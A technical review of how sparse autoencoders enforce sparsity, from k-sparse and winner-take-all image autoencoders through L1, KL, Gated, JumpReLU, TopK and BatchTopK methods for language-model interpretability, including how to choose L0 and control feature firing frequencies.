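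The rule fixes per-sample sparsity during training, but it doesn't control how often each feature is among the k largest. When k is small, some features die. Makhzani and Frey explain that early passes through the data assign individual features to groups of images, much as K-means does. Later passes keep selecting and strengthening the same features, while the rest receive no gradient.

Their remedy is to start with a large k. For a final k of 15 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they lower k steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training and then keep it there. With 1,000 features, this lowers the average firing frequency from 10% to 1.5%. Warm-up serves the same purpose for an L1 coefficient, and in both cases someone has to choose the schedule.

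The final value of k also matters. The table gives the error rates of a simple classifier trained on the features.

| Dataset | k | Share of features kept in training | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 features | 40 | 4% | 1.54% |
| | 25 | 2.5% | 1.35% |
| | 10 | 1% | 2.10% |
| NORB, 4,000 features | 200 | 5% | 10.4% |
| | 150 | 3.75% | 8.6% |
| | 75 | 1.9% | 9.5% |

When k is large, the features are very local, each representing something like a short piece of a pen stroke, and a linear classifier can't combine them well. As k falls, each feature must represent more of the image, so the strokes get longer. At k = 10 on MNIST, the features resemble whole digits and no longer divide the image into reusable parts.

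These results are more informative about sparsity than the comparisons between different algorithms, because k varies while the training method stays the same. However, the classifier used more active features than the autoencoder did in training, because Makhzani and Frey found that this worked slightly better. Their best MNIST result used 25 active features in training and 75 in classification, and their best NORB result used 150 and 300.

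"k-Sparse Autoencoders" also compares its method with other autoencoders. The best of these on MNIST, which combined corrupted inputs with random removal of hidden units, had an error of 1.60%. The comparison included no autoencoder with an L1 or target penalty, so it can't show that fixing k works better than either penalty.

### Keeping k percent of samples for each feature

Makhzani and Frey's winner-take-all autoencoder applies the same idea to the columns of the activation table. For each feature, it keeps the largest k percent of activations in a batch and sets the rest to zero. With a batch of 100 images and k = 5, each feature keeps its five largest activations.

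In a reply to reviewers published by NIPS, the conference that accepted their paper, Makhzani and Frey explained that they wanted to stop features from dying and from being used for every image. They said that every batch updates every feature, so training needs no schedule. One reviewer pointed out that this holds only if the feature is active somewhere in the batch. A ReLU feature that outputs zero on all 100 images in a batch has no positive activation to keep, so it gets no gradient.

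The limit controls per-feature sparsity but not per-sample sparsity. With 2,000 features and a rate of 5%, the average L0 in a training batch is at most 100. But in a batch of 100 images, all 2,000 features could activate on the same five, and only the reconstruction error discourages this. The target penalty doesn't control per-sample sparsity either. The limit is also the same for common and rare features, so during training, the feature for a pattern that appears in 20% of images can activate on at most 5% of all images in a batch.

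The winner-take-all autoencoder had an error of 1.20% on MNIST, compared with 1.35% for the k-sparse autoencoder. This doesn't show that per-feature limits are better than per-sample limits, for several reasons:

- The difference is 15 of the 10,000 test images, which is about the size of the sampling error.
- The winner-take-all autoencoder had 2,000 features and the k-sparse autoencoder had 1,000. Makhzani and Frey themselves attribute the improvement to being able to train larger networks.
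- The classifiers were of different types.
- Makhzani and Frey turned off the winner-take-all limit after training, so the classifier received ordinary ReLU activations with no limit on how often a feature fired.

Too much or too little sparsity had similar effects to those in the k-sparse autoencoder. With a high rate, the features were too local to be useful for classification, and with a very low rate they were too global to divide the image into parts.

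Makhzani and Frey also built a convolutional version, which applies each feature at every position in an image and keeps only its strongest response. When a reviewer asked why they kept only one, they replied that keeping more lowered the reconstruction error but raised the classification error, because the features became less sharp. The best sparsity level therefore depends on whether one judges features by reconstruction or by classification.

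### Direct tests of L1 against the KL penalty

None of these experiments compared L1 with a target penalty while keeping everything else the same. Coates and colleagues tested target penalties without L1, and Makhzani and Frey's comparisons left out L1 and KL autoencoders. In their 2012 review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent noted that researchers used several penalties on hidden activations but that "a clear comparative analysis is still lacking".

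Two papers at a July 2015 conference compared sparsity penalties for autoencoders. Jiang, Rong and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical analysis of different sparse penalties for autoencoder*, tested L1, L2, KL and the Student-t penalty, a smooth relative of L1, on five image datasets. All four gave sparser codes and better classification than no penalty. *Comparison of auto-encoders with different sparsity regularizers* (2015) tested the KL penalty against two penalties from sparse coding and also varied the activation function.

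Two later papers compare L1 and KL numerically. Li, Zurada and Wu (2018), in *Sparse Representation Learning of Data by Autoencoders with L1/2 Regularization*, used both as baselines for their own penalty. The L1 and KL autoencoders each had 196 sigmoid features and were trained with the same optimiser. Amini and Ghaemmaghami, in *Sparse Autoencoders Using Non-smooth Regularization*, proposed a new way to train with L1 and chose the settings for every method by grid search. Both papers used the autoencoders to initialise a deeper classifier, then fine-tuned all its weights on labelled images.

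| Test | KL accuracy | L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, MNIST before fine-tuning | 80.21% | 86.01% |
| Li and colleagues, MNIST after fine-tuning | 97.36% | 97.42% |
| Amini and Ghaemmaghami, MNIST after fine-tuning | 97.93% | 98.05% |
| Amini and Ghaemmaghami, NORB after fine-tuning | 86.46% | 86.85% |
| Amini and Ghaemmaghami, SVHN after fine-tuning | 81.15% | 81.36% |

(SVHN is a set of street-level photographs of house numbers.) L1 did better in every row, but neither paper isolates the effect of the penalty.

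The only large gap, 5.8 points before fine-tuning, probably reflects penalty strength. Li and colleagues took their settings from earlier work: a coefficient of 0.01 for L1, and a target of 0.1 with a weight of 3 for KL. For a feature with an average activation of 0.2, the slope of the KL penalty is 3 × 0.1/(0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.9, so it pushes that feature down about 190 times as hard as L1 does. The L1 autoencoder was therefore much freer to reconstruct its inputs, which would also explain its lower reconstruction error on ten sample digits (4.8, compared with 7.6 for KL). Testing the type of penalty would require matching the two codes on sparsity, but Li and colleagues measured the sparseness of the weights, which doesn't show how many features were active.

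Amini and Ghaemmaghami tuned both penalties and measured the sparsity of the codes with the Gini index, which is 0 when all activations are equal and close to 1 when a few features account for nearly all the activation. On MNIST and SVHN, their L1 autoencoder had both the sparsest codes and the lowest reconstruction error of the methods with a sparsity penalty. On NORB, its codes were again much sparser, but its reconstruction error wasn't the lowest.

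However, they trained the L1 autoencoder with a different algorithm. It keeps a second copy of the activations, applies the L1 threshold to that copy, and gradually forces the network's real activations to match it, so training begins with a dense code that slowly becomes sparse. They chose this algorithm because the L1 penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which causes problems for gradient descent. But their features were sigmoids, which never reach zero, so ordinary gradient descent would have worked, as it did for the KL autoencoder. The L1 autoencoder's advantage could come from the gradual schedule instead of the L1 penalty. The advantage was also small, at one to two times the standard deviation between runs.

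The new L1 algorithm reduces L1's advantage in tuning. The grid search had to find one sparsity setting for L1 and two for KL, but the algorithm also needs a starting value for its schedule, a rate of decrease and a number of steps. Amini and Ghaemmaghami report that the rate of decrease doesn't need to be precise.

### How accuracy relates to sparsity

A linear classifier can reach the same accuracy on codes with very different sparsity. For example, if we add a small constant to a feature's activation on every sample, the feature fires on all of them, but the classifier can cancel the change by adjusting its constant term. If we shrink all of a feature's activations by the same factor, the classifier can undo most of the effect by giving that feature a larger weight.

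Adding up activations over parts of an image hides even more. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so a 6 by 6 patch fits in 729 positions, or about 180 in each quarter of the image. Coates and colleagues gave the classifier only each feature's total for each quarter. Shuffling a feature's activations among the positions within a quarter doesn't change that total, so the classifier would receive the same input whether the active features were spread over all the patches or concentrated on a few. With this procedure, accuracy can't be used to tell how many features are active on a patch.

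Fine-tuning causes a different problem because it changes the encoder's weights after training with the sparsity penalty. The final accuracy then measures how good a starting point the penalty provided, and the code may no longer be as sparse as the penalty made it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning reduced the difference between L1 and KL on MNIST from 5.8 points to 0.06.

Accuracy is more useful for choosing a sparsity level within one method, as when Makhzani and Frey varied k, although the best level also depends on the classifier. They thought the local features learned at k = 100 were too primitive for a linear classifier, but suggested that the same features could be a good starting point for a deep network, which has more layers to combine them.

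## Language-model experiments: L1 against a set number of active features

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models count the active features directly and judge a method by how well it reconstructs the model's activations at a given count, called L0. In 2023 they usually used an L1 penalty to get a low L0. In 2024 several groups replaced it with methods that choose the active features without shrinking their activations, and some of these methods let the user set L0 in advance.

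### L1 and the λ sweep

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) credit Ng's lecture notes with the original autoencoder design, but language-model researchers did not adopt Ng's target penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained their 2023 autoencoders on squared error plus an L1 penalty, and others followed them. L1 suits ReLU features and doesn't require researchers to guess how often each one should fire. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (April 2024), Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues still used the L1 training loss as a proxy for autoencoder quality, because the field had no accepted measure of it.

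Researchers compare values of λ by training several autoencoders that differ only in λ, then plotting each one's L0 against its reconstruction quality. A larger λ usually gives a lower L0 and worse reconstructions, so the points trace a curve. One method beats another if it reconstructs better at every L0.

Researchers usually test reconstruction quality by replacing the language model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", where 100% means the model predicts as well as with the original activations and 0% means it predicts as badly as with the activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues object that setting the activations to zero worsens predictions so much that even poor autoencoders score well. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, scores 98.2% on GPT-4, but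 with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

### Measured shrinkage and Gated autoencoders

An L1 penalty makes active features too small, by λ/2 in the one-feature case. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this shrinkage with a number γ, which is 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and below 1 when they are too short. For L1 autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, γ was below 1 and fell as λ rose.

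The encoder of an L1 autoencoder does two jobs, since it determines both which features are active and how strongly. The penalty is useful only for the first job. A Gated autoencoder therefore computes two values for each feature:

- **The gate** is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The feature is on if this value is positive.
- **The magnitude** is an ordinary ReLU activation. It uses the same direction as the gate but has its own scale and constant, and it counts only if the gate is on.

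The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values. Whether a feature is on depends only on the sign of its gate value, so with this penalty alone, training could shrink all the gate's weights toward zero and reduce the penalty to almost nothing while the same features stayed on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by adding a second error term, which measures how far a frozen copy of the decoder is from reconstructing the sample from the gate values.

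The gate values are then trained on roughly the same problem as the activations of an L1 autoencoder, so they shrink too, but the magnitudes no longer have to shrink with them. With λ = 1, a feature of true strength 0.6 gets a gate value of 0.1, which is enough to switch it on, and its magnitude can still be 0.6. In the trained Gated autoencoders, γ was close to 1.

Enlarging the activations of a trained L1 autoencoder did not fully repair it, so L1 training had also produced worse encoder or decoder directions. The worse directions are probably the smaller part of the problem, because re-optimising only the sizes of the activations closed 91% of the reconstruction gap in the 2026 experiment.

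Gated autoencoders still require a sweep over λ. Each training step also takes up to 50% more compute, because the decoder runs twice.

### JumpReLU: a threshold for each feature and a price for each active one

Because the gate and the magnitude share a direction, a Gated autoencoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU activation function. JumpReLU outputs zero when a feature's weighted input is below a threshold θ and passes the input through unchanged when it is above. *Jumping Ahead* trains these thresholds directly and replaces L1 with a price per active feature:

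JumpReLU objective for one sample = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0.

If a sample contains a single feature with strength z, leaving the feature off adds z² to the squared error, and switching it on adds λ to the penalty. The feature should therefore be on when z is above √λ, and its activation should then be exactly z. Under L1, the threshold is λ/2, and the activation above it is z − λ/2.

L0 has no useful gradient on a single sample. Averaged over many samples it does, since a slightly higher threshold switches off all the activations just above it. Each of these saves λ and adds something to the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that the gradient of the average objective with respect to a feature's threshold is

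(average increase in error per activation switched off − λ) × density of weighted inputs at the threshold.

For a single feature the increase in error is θ², so the gradient is zero at θ = √λ, as expected. The gradient estimate uses only the inputs that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. It is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The penalty changes only the thresholds, so the gradients for the other weights come from the reconstruction error alone.

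This method adds two settings, the window width and the initial threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set both to 0.001 for inputs with a mean squared length of 1, and found these values transferred well between models and layers. The main setting is still λ, and the L0 it will produce is unknown before training.

### TopK and BatchTopK: a fixed count

TopK, which Makhzani and Frey tested on images, needs no λ because its objective has no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the k largest activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k, so in practice L0 equals k.

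Without further measures, up to 90% of the features in the TopK autoencoders died. Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an extra error term, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the live features missed, reduced this to 7% in the largest autoencoder. TopK removes the sparsity coefficient, but the extra term has its own weight and number of features to set.

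A fixed k gives every token the same number of active features, although some tokens need more than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n samples, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. After training, a single threshold for all features replaces the batch rule, so that a token's active features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. The average L0 on new text can then differ from k.

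One BatchTopK autoencoder activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. TopK would have activated k features on that marker every time.

*Priors in Time* (2025) derives TopK and BatchTopK as constrained optimisation problems, in which the constraint acts like a penalty. TopK amounts to a penalty per active feature, set separately for each sample so that exactly k features are active. BatchTopK amounts to using the same penalty per active feature across the whole batch, which makes it more like JumpReLU.

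The table shows each rule applied to two samples, assuming three features with perpendicular directions. The true strengths are 10, 0.6 and 0.2 in the plain sample and 9, 4 and 2 in the rich one.

| Rule | Plain sample | Rich sample | L0 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 9.5, 0.1, 0 | 8.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 2 and 3 |
| Gated, λ = 1 | 10, 0.6, 0 | 9, 4, 2 | 2 and 3 |
| JumpReLU, price ¼ | 10, 0.6, 0 | 9, 4, 2 | 2 and 3 |
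| TopK, k = 2 | 10, 0.6, 0 | 9, 4, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 10, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 2 | 1 and 3 |

TopK and BatchTopK both use four active features here. TopK keeps a feature with strength 0.6 and drops one with strength 2, for a total squared error of 4.04. BatchTopK keeps the feature with strength 2 and drops the one with strength 0.6, for an error of 0.40.

### How large the improvements were

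The four papers tested their methods on different language models and at different levels of sparsity.

| Comparison | Language model and location | L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated against L1 | one-layer model; five layers of Pythia-2.8B; four layers of Gemma-7B | from a few to about 200 | about half as many active features for similar fidelity |
| TopK against L1 and Gated | GPT-2 small, layer 8; GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | tens to hundreds | lower squared error than L1, similar to Gated; less damage to predictions than either |
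| JumpReLU against Gated and TopK | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | mostly below 200 | better than Gated; equal to TopK or slightly better |
| BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, layer 8; Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16, 32 and 64 | better than TopK; better than JumpReLU on GPT-2, mixed on Gemma |

On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at every k, but k = 16 was the only value at which it also degraded the model's predictions less.

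Only the Gated and TopK experiments included an ordinary L1 autoencoder. In the Gated experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more features to make up for the difference in compute, which favored L1. TopK's advantage over L1 grew with the number of features. These results are strong evidence that L1 gives worse reconstruction than Gated or TopK. Later differences between L1's replacements are smaller, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their own JumpReLU a mild improvement over earlier methods.

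The evidence that the features became easier to understand is weaker. In the Gated study, raters scored 342 features from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable). Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In *Jumping Ahead*, five raters judged 405 features from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with L0 near 20, 75 or 150, and found the three types about equally interpretable.

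Gao and colleagues compared TopK and L1 features on GPT-2 small by describing each feature with short patterns of tokens and checking how well the patterns predicted when it fired. At a similar L0, the patterns correctly predicted a share of activations more than 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for L1 features, with only slightly more false positives. They attribute this to TopK setting weak, spurious activations to zero.

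### Targets for L0

The target penalty asks every feature for the same average activation. In an appendix, *Jumping Ahead* uses a target in a different way, as a desired number of active features for the whole code. For a sample with L active features and a target T, the penalty is

λ(L/T − 1)².

When L features are already active, activating one more changes this penalty by λ(2(L − T) + 1)/T². For T = 50 and λ = 1, the change is 0.040 when 100 features are active and almost zero at 50. At 30 it is −0.016, so activating another feature lowers the objective. The coefficient of the older target penalty changes sign in the same way, but it depends on one feature's average over the samples, whereas the change here depends on how many features are active on one sample.

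Because Rajamanoharan and colleagues compute the penalty on each sample before averaging, it also responds to variation between samples. Its average is

λ[(mean L0/T − 1)² + (variance of L0)/T²].

In the earlier example of 1,000 on/off features that each fire on 5% of samples, L1 and the KL penalty are the same whether the features fire independently or all at once. With T = 50, the squared L0 penalty is 0.019λ when they fire independently and 19λ when they all fire together. The squared L0 penalty therefore depends on how many features fire on each sample. It can't make that number equal across samples, because it adjusts only the thresholds, and each threshold applies to all samples.

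With λ = 1, autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B ended training with an average L0 close to their targets, and they reconstructed about as well as JumpReLU autoencoders trained with the plain sparsity penalty. So setting a target removed the need to search for λ, at least in that layer.

Other researchers keep an ordinary penalty and change λ during training until the code has the sparsity they want:

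- *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) adjusts the L1 penalty in small steps to hold L0 at a target, so that differences in sparsity don't distort its comparisons.
- *SynthSAEBench* multiplies λ by a factor that rises when a running average of L0 is above the target and falls when it is below. The factor changes by at most 0.03% per step, and a hundred times more slowly when L0 is already moving toward the target, to avoid overshooting.
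- *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) raises or lowers λ by 1% after each stretch of training, but its target is for the L1 norm, not for L0.

The last method is a target penalty with one target for the sum of the features' average activations instead of one for each feature. It doesn't hold L0 at a set value.

These controllers replace one unknown with several settings. The one in *SynthSAEBench* has two smoothing factors, a gain, a scale, a slowdown factor and limits on how far λ can move. But unlike a fixed λ, a controller measures the quantity it is meant to control and corrects for errors, so its settings need not be exact.

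Setting a target number of active features avoids having to guess which λ will produce it. To raise L0 from 16 to 64 with JumpReLU, Bussmann and colleagues had to divide λ by 5 for GPT-2 small (from 0.004 to 0.0008) and by 20 for Gemma 2 2B (from 0.02 to 0.001).

A target for L0 is a much weaker requirement than a target for each feature's firing frequency. Average L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, so an L0 target fixes only that sum, and the data determine how it is divided among the features. With 131,072 features and an average L0 of 50, one feature can fire on 20% of tokens and another on one in a million. If every feature had the same target, both would have to fire on about 0.04% of tokens.

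The same freedom means that features can fire at quite different rates in autoencoders with equal L0. At an L0 of about 70 on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had a small group of features that fired very often. Gated autoencoders had no such group but had more features that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens.

### Choosing k

Someone who sets L0 directly still has to choose its value. They can't choose it by minimizing reconstruction error, because the error keeps falling as k rises. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error in autoencoders trained on GPT-4, scaled so that always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. With 131,072 features, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 at k = 32, 0.34 at k = 128 and 0.27 at k = 512.

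Lower error doesn't always mean better features, and the best k depends on what the features are for. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tested whether single features could detect 61 known properties of text, such as its language or sentiment. The scores improved as k rose, then got worse, and k = 512 was past the best value. Features were easiest to describe by token patterns when k was small, but increasing k, up to a point, meant that removing one feature affected fewer of the model's predictions.

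*Sparse but Wrong* makes a stronger claim, that each autoencoder has a correct L0, determined by the data and its number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this on artificial data with five features, each active on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. The fifth feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its directions for the first four features each gained a component of the fifth, which was negative when the correlation was negative.

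A small example from their proof shows why. Feature A occurs alone on 40% of samples, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both always have strength 1. The true L0 is 1.2, but the autoencoder may use only one feature per sample. With the correct directions, it misses B whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. If its first feature points along a mixture of 0.6 A and 0.4 B, the error falls to 0.154. If its first feature represents A and its second represents A and B combined, the error falls to zero. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore favors features that combine several things, while interpretability researchers want features that each represent one thing.

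Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when some samples contain more than k true features, the correct solution isn't even a local minimum of the error. Their theorem requires only that features occur together, not that they be correlated, but uncorrelated features didn't mix in their experiments. This is possibly because the theorem assumes an autoencoder without bias terms, whereas a real decoder can use its bias to supply the average contribution of a missing feature.

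With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 got every feature at least partly wrong. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same L0. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also mixed features but learned many correctly.

The 2024 comparisons rank methods by reconstruction at a fixed L0. When that L0 is below its true value, the ranking can put a wrong autoencoder ahead of a correct one. A small advantage in reconstruction at an L0 of 16 or 32 is therefore poor evidence of better features. The finding that L1 shrinks activations is unaffected, because the Gated study measured shrinkage separately.

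### The best L0 in real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions. They reasoned that directions which all contain part of the same common feature will resemble one another. On the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders with an L0 of about 200 also did best on more than 100 tasks that test whether a few features can detect a labelled property of the text. Most openly available autoencoders in their survey had an L0 below 100.

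The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these models, and the results of Gao and colleagues on GPT-2 small also suggest that the best value lies between the extremes. The evidence for 200 itself is weaker. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the similarity more to rule out bad values than to find the best one. The correct L0 also depends on width. On their artificial data, it was 11 for an autoencoder with 50 features and about 7.6 for one with 25.

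There may be no single correct L0 for a whole autoencoder. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some BatchTopK features seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some features and too high for others, because BatchTopK applies the same cut-off to all features. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature and did much better than BatchTopK on the detection tasks at high L0.

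Another advantage of JumpReLU on the artificial data was that its L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ. A fixed k can't adapt to the data this way, so choosing λ may sometimes be safer than guessing k, even though λ has no obvious meaning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this only for data with known features and for Anthropic's version of JumpReLU.

How an autoencoder reaches its final L0 also matters. One that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This favours the λ warm-up in most L1 recipes and Makhzani and Frey's method of lowering k during training, since both begin with too many active features.

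### Methods in use since 2025

Google DeepMind uses JumpReLU with a target L0. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training used a quadratic L0 penalty and a separate penalty on features that fire too often. The model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists target L0 ranges of 10 to 20, 30 to 60, and 60 to 150. All three are below the 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for Gemma 2 2B, although the best value could differ for Gemma 3.

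Anthropic also moved to JumpReLU in 2025, with a penalty partway between L1 and a count of active features. For each feature with activation a and decoder length 1, the penalty is λ tanh(4a). Its slope is 4λ near a = 0, 0.28λ at a = 0.5 and 0.005λ at a = 1. It therefore pushes weak activations down as L1 does, but is nearly constant for strong activations, so it barely shrinks them. An extra term raises the inputs of dead features until they fire again.

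Smaller groups often prefer BatchTopK. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post, says most practitioners avoid JumpReLU because BatchTopK is much easier to train. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders.

*SynthSAEBench* compared L1 with its successors in 2026 on its artificial data, at matched L0 values from 15 to 45. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well. Reconstruction quality was again misleading for two other designs. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose active features one after another, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. The best match to the true features came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct each sample from smaller subsets of their features, even though their reconstructions were poor.

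L1 generally did badly in this comparison, even with a controller to give it the right L0. The one exception was when the strength of each feature varied greatly from sample to sample. L1 then found the directions of the true features more accurately than any other method, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

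## Language-model experiments: controlling how often each feature fires

A target for L0 fixes only the sum of the features' firing frequencies. Some language-model experiments act on each feature's frequency, as the older target penalty tried to do. Most of them don't use a single target for all features, because the features of a language model fire at very different rates.

### One target and unequal frequencies

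Ayonrinde counted how often each feature fires in the open TopK autoencoders from Gao and colleagues. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf curve, as word counts do in ordinary text. The i-th most common feature fires on a share of tokens roughly proportional to 1/(i + 6.8).

Ayonrinde's narrowest autoencoder has 3,072 features and an average firing frequency of 0.8%. Under this formula, its most common feature would fire on 52% of tokens and its rarest on 0.13%. Only about 500 features would fire more often than average. A target of 0.8% for every feature would give the same L0, but it would lower the firing frequencies of those 500 features and raise those of the other 2,500 or so.

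The mismatch grows with the width. With 131,072 features, an L0 of 50 requires a target of 0.00038. At that target, the KL penalty's coefficient is about −37β for an on/off feature that fires on one token in 100,000 and 1.2β for one that fires on 20% of tokens. The penalty pushes the rare feature up about 30 times as hard as it pushes the common one down.

Rare features can be among the most useful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs). It fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples (0.03%) but was one of the easiest to interpret. The study found no correlation between how often features fired and how interpretable they were.

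At the other extreme, Zhang and Wang found that most types of autoencoder, including L1, Gated and JumpReLU, typically have at least one feature that fires on 99% of tokens or more. For TopK, the median firing rate of the most frequent feature was 60%. Usually only a few features in 10,000 fire on more than 90% of tokens, but in one JumpReLU autoencoder 10% of features did. Even with 4,000 features, the smallest size in their benchmark, that would mean an L0 above 360.

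Some features fire on almost every input, or on none, because of how training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained identical autoencoders on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3. In layers with many dead features, the activations contain a large, nearly constant offset. Features that point along the offset start out firing on nearly every input, and those that point against it never fire. Centring the data makes the initial frequencies depend on the inputs, and a sparsity penalty alone cannot do this.

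The frequency of a rare feature is also hard to measure. A feature with a frequency of 0.00001 doesn't fire in 96% of batches of 4,096 tokens. A running average with a decay rate of 0.99, the highest Hinton suggests, covers the equivalent of about 815,000 tokens. The feature fires about eight times in those tokens, so the estimate is typically off by 35%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 10 million tokens, or 2,400 batches, and the weights change during that time.

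### Farrell's minimum frequency

Farrell tried to control firing frequency directly in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*. A true count of active features has no useful gradient, so Farrell estimated the frequency of feature j as

sⱼ = average over samples of aᵢⱼ/(aᵢⱼ + ε), with ε = 0.2.

An activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.2 counts as 0.5, and one of 2 counts as 0.91. The slope is 5 at zero but 0.04 at an activation of 2, so a penalty on sⱼ mostly removes weak activations and barely shrinks strong ones. The estimate also reflects much of the weak, constant activity that barely shows up in a plain average: a feature that equals 0.04 on every token has an average activation of 0.04 but an estimated frequency of 0.17.

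The training objective adds two penalties to the squared error:

λ₀ Σⱼ sⱼ + λₘᵢₙ Σⱼ max(0, log₁₀ sₘᵢₙ − log₁₀ sⱼ).

The first sum approximates L0. The second penalizes features that fire less often than a minimum frequency, sₘᵢₙ, of 0.00001. A feature at a tenth of the minimum adds λₘᵢₙ to the loss, and one at a hundredth adds 2λₘᵢₙ. This one-sided version of the target penalty pushes nearly dead features to fire more often but lets the rest fire at different rates. Because one batch is too small to measure such low frequencies, Farrell computed the penalty's value from an average over many steps and took the gradient from the current batch.

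Farrell trained sparse autoencoders on layer 1 activations from GPT-2 small and compared the results with those of an existing L1 autoencoder that also used a technique for reviving dead features.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| λ₀ = 0.00003 | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| λ₀ = 0.000035 | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
| λ₀ = 0.00005 | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
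| λ₀ = 0.00007 | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| λ₀ = 0.00009 | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

Three of the new autoencoders had both a lower L0 and a lower error than the L1 reference. Both penalties seem to matter. Without the minimum frequency, at least half the features often died and the error was a few times higher. With the minimum frequency and an ordinary L1 penalty, the error was similar but L0 was about twice as high.

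The comparison includes only one L1 autoencoder, so it doesn't show how the method compares with a full sweep over λ. Farrell also removed a bias term that the reference used, but removing it from the L1 setup made little difference. Farrell found a random selection of the new features interpretable but didn't compare them systematically with L1 features.

This objective does not specifically limit dense features. The autoencoder with λ₀ = 0.00007 had seven features that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 reference had none. Several of the seven tracked position, such as the first three tokens of a text.

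Farrell also tried penalizing the squared difference between each feature's estimated frequency and a target frequency, which is close to the older target penalty. This worked to some extent, but no better than the version with a minimum. Setting a maximum frequency gave a similar result.

### Feature Choice and Mutual Choice

Ayonrinde's autoencoders control how often features fire by deciding which entries of the activation table to keep. In a batch of 1,536 tokens with 3,072 features, keeping 0.8% of the entries means keeping about 37,700. Mutual Choice keeps the largest entries anywhere in the table, which makes it nearly the same as BatchTopK. Feature Choice gives each feature its own number of tokens, m, and keeps that feature's m largest activations.

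Winner-take-all autoencoders for images use the same m for every feature, which here would give each feature about 12 tokens per batch. Ayonrinde instead sets m by the Zipf curve, so the most common feature gets about 800 tokens and the rarest gets 2. One can fit the curve's two parameters to an existing autoencoder or search for them. Ayonrinde reports that similar values work for different widths.

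On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the Zipf version recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss than the uniform version. This is the most direct evidence that making all features fire equally often harms reconstruction. It is weaker evidence for the Zipf curve itself, since other unequal distributions might do as well. The training procedure may also have favoured the Zipf version, because the autoencoders were first trained with Mutual Choice, which lets frequencies become unequal, and then fine-tuned with Feature Choice.

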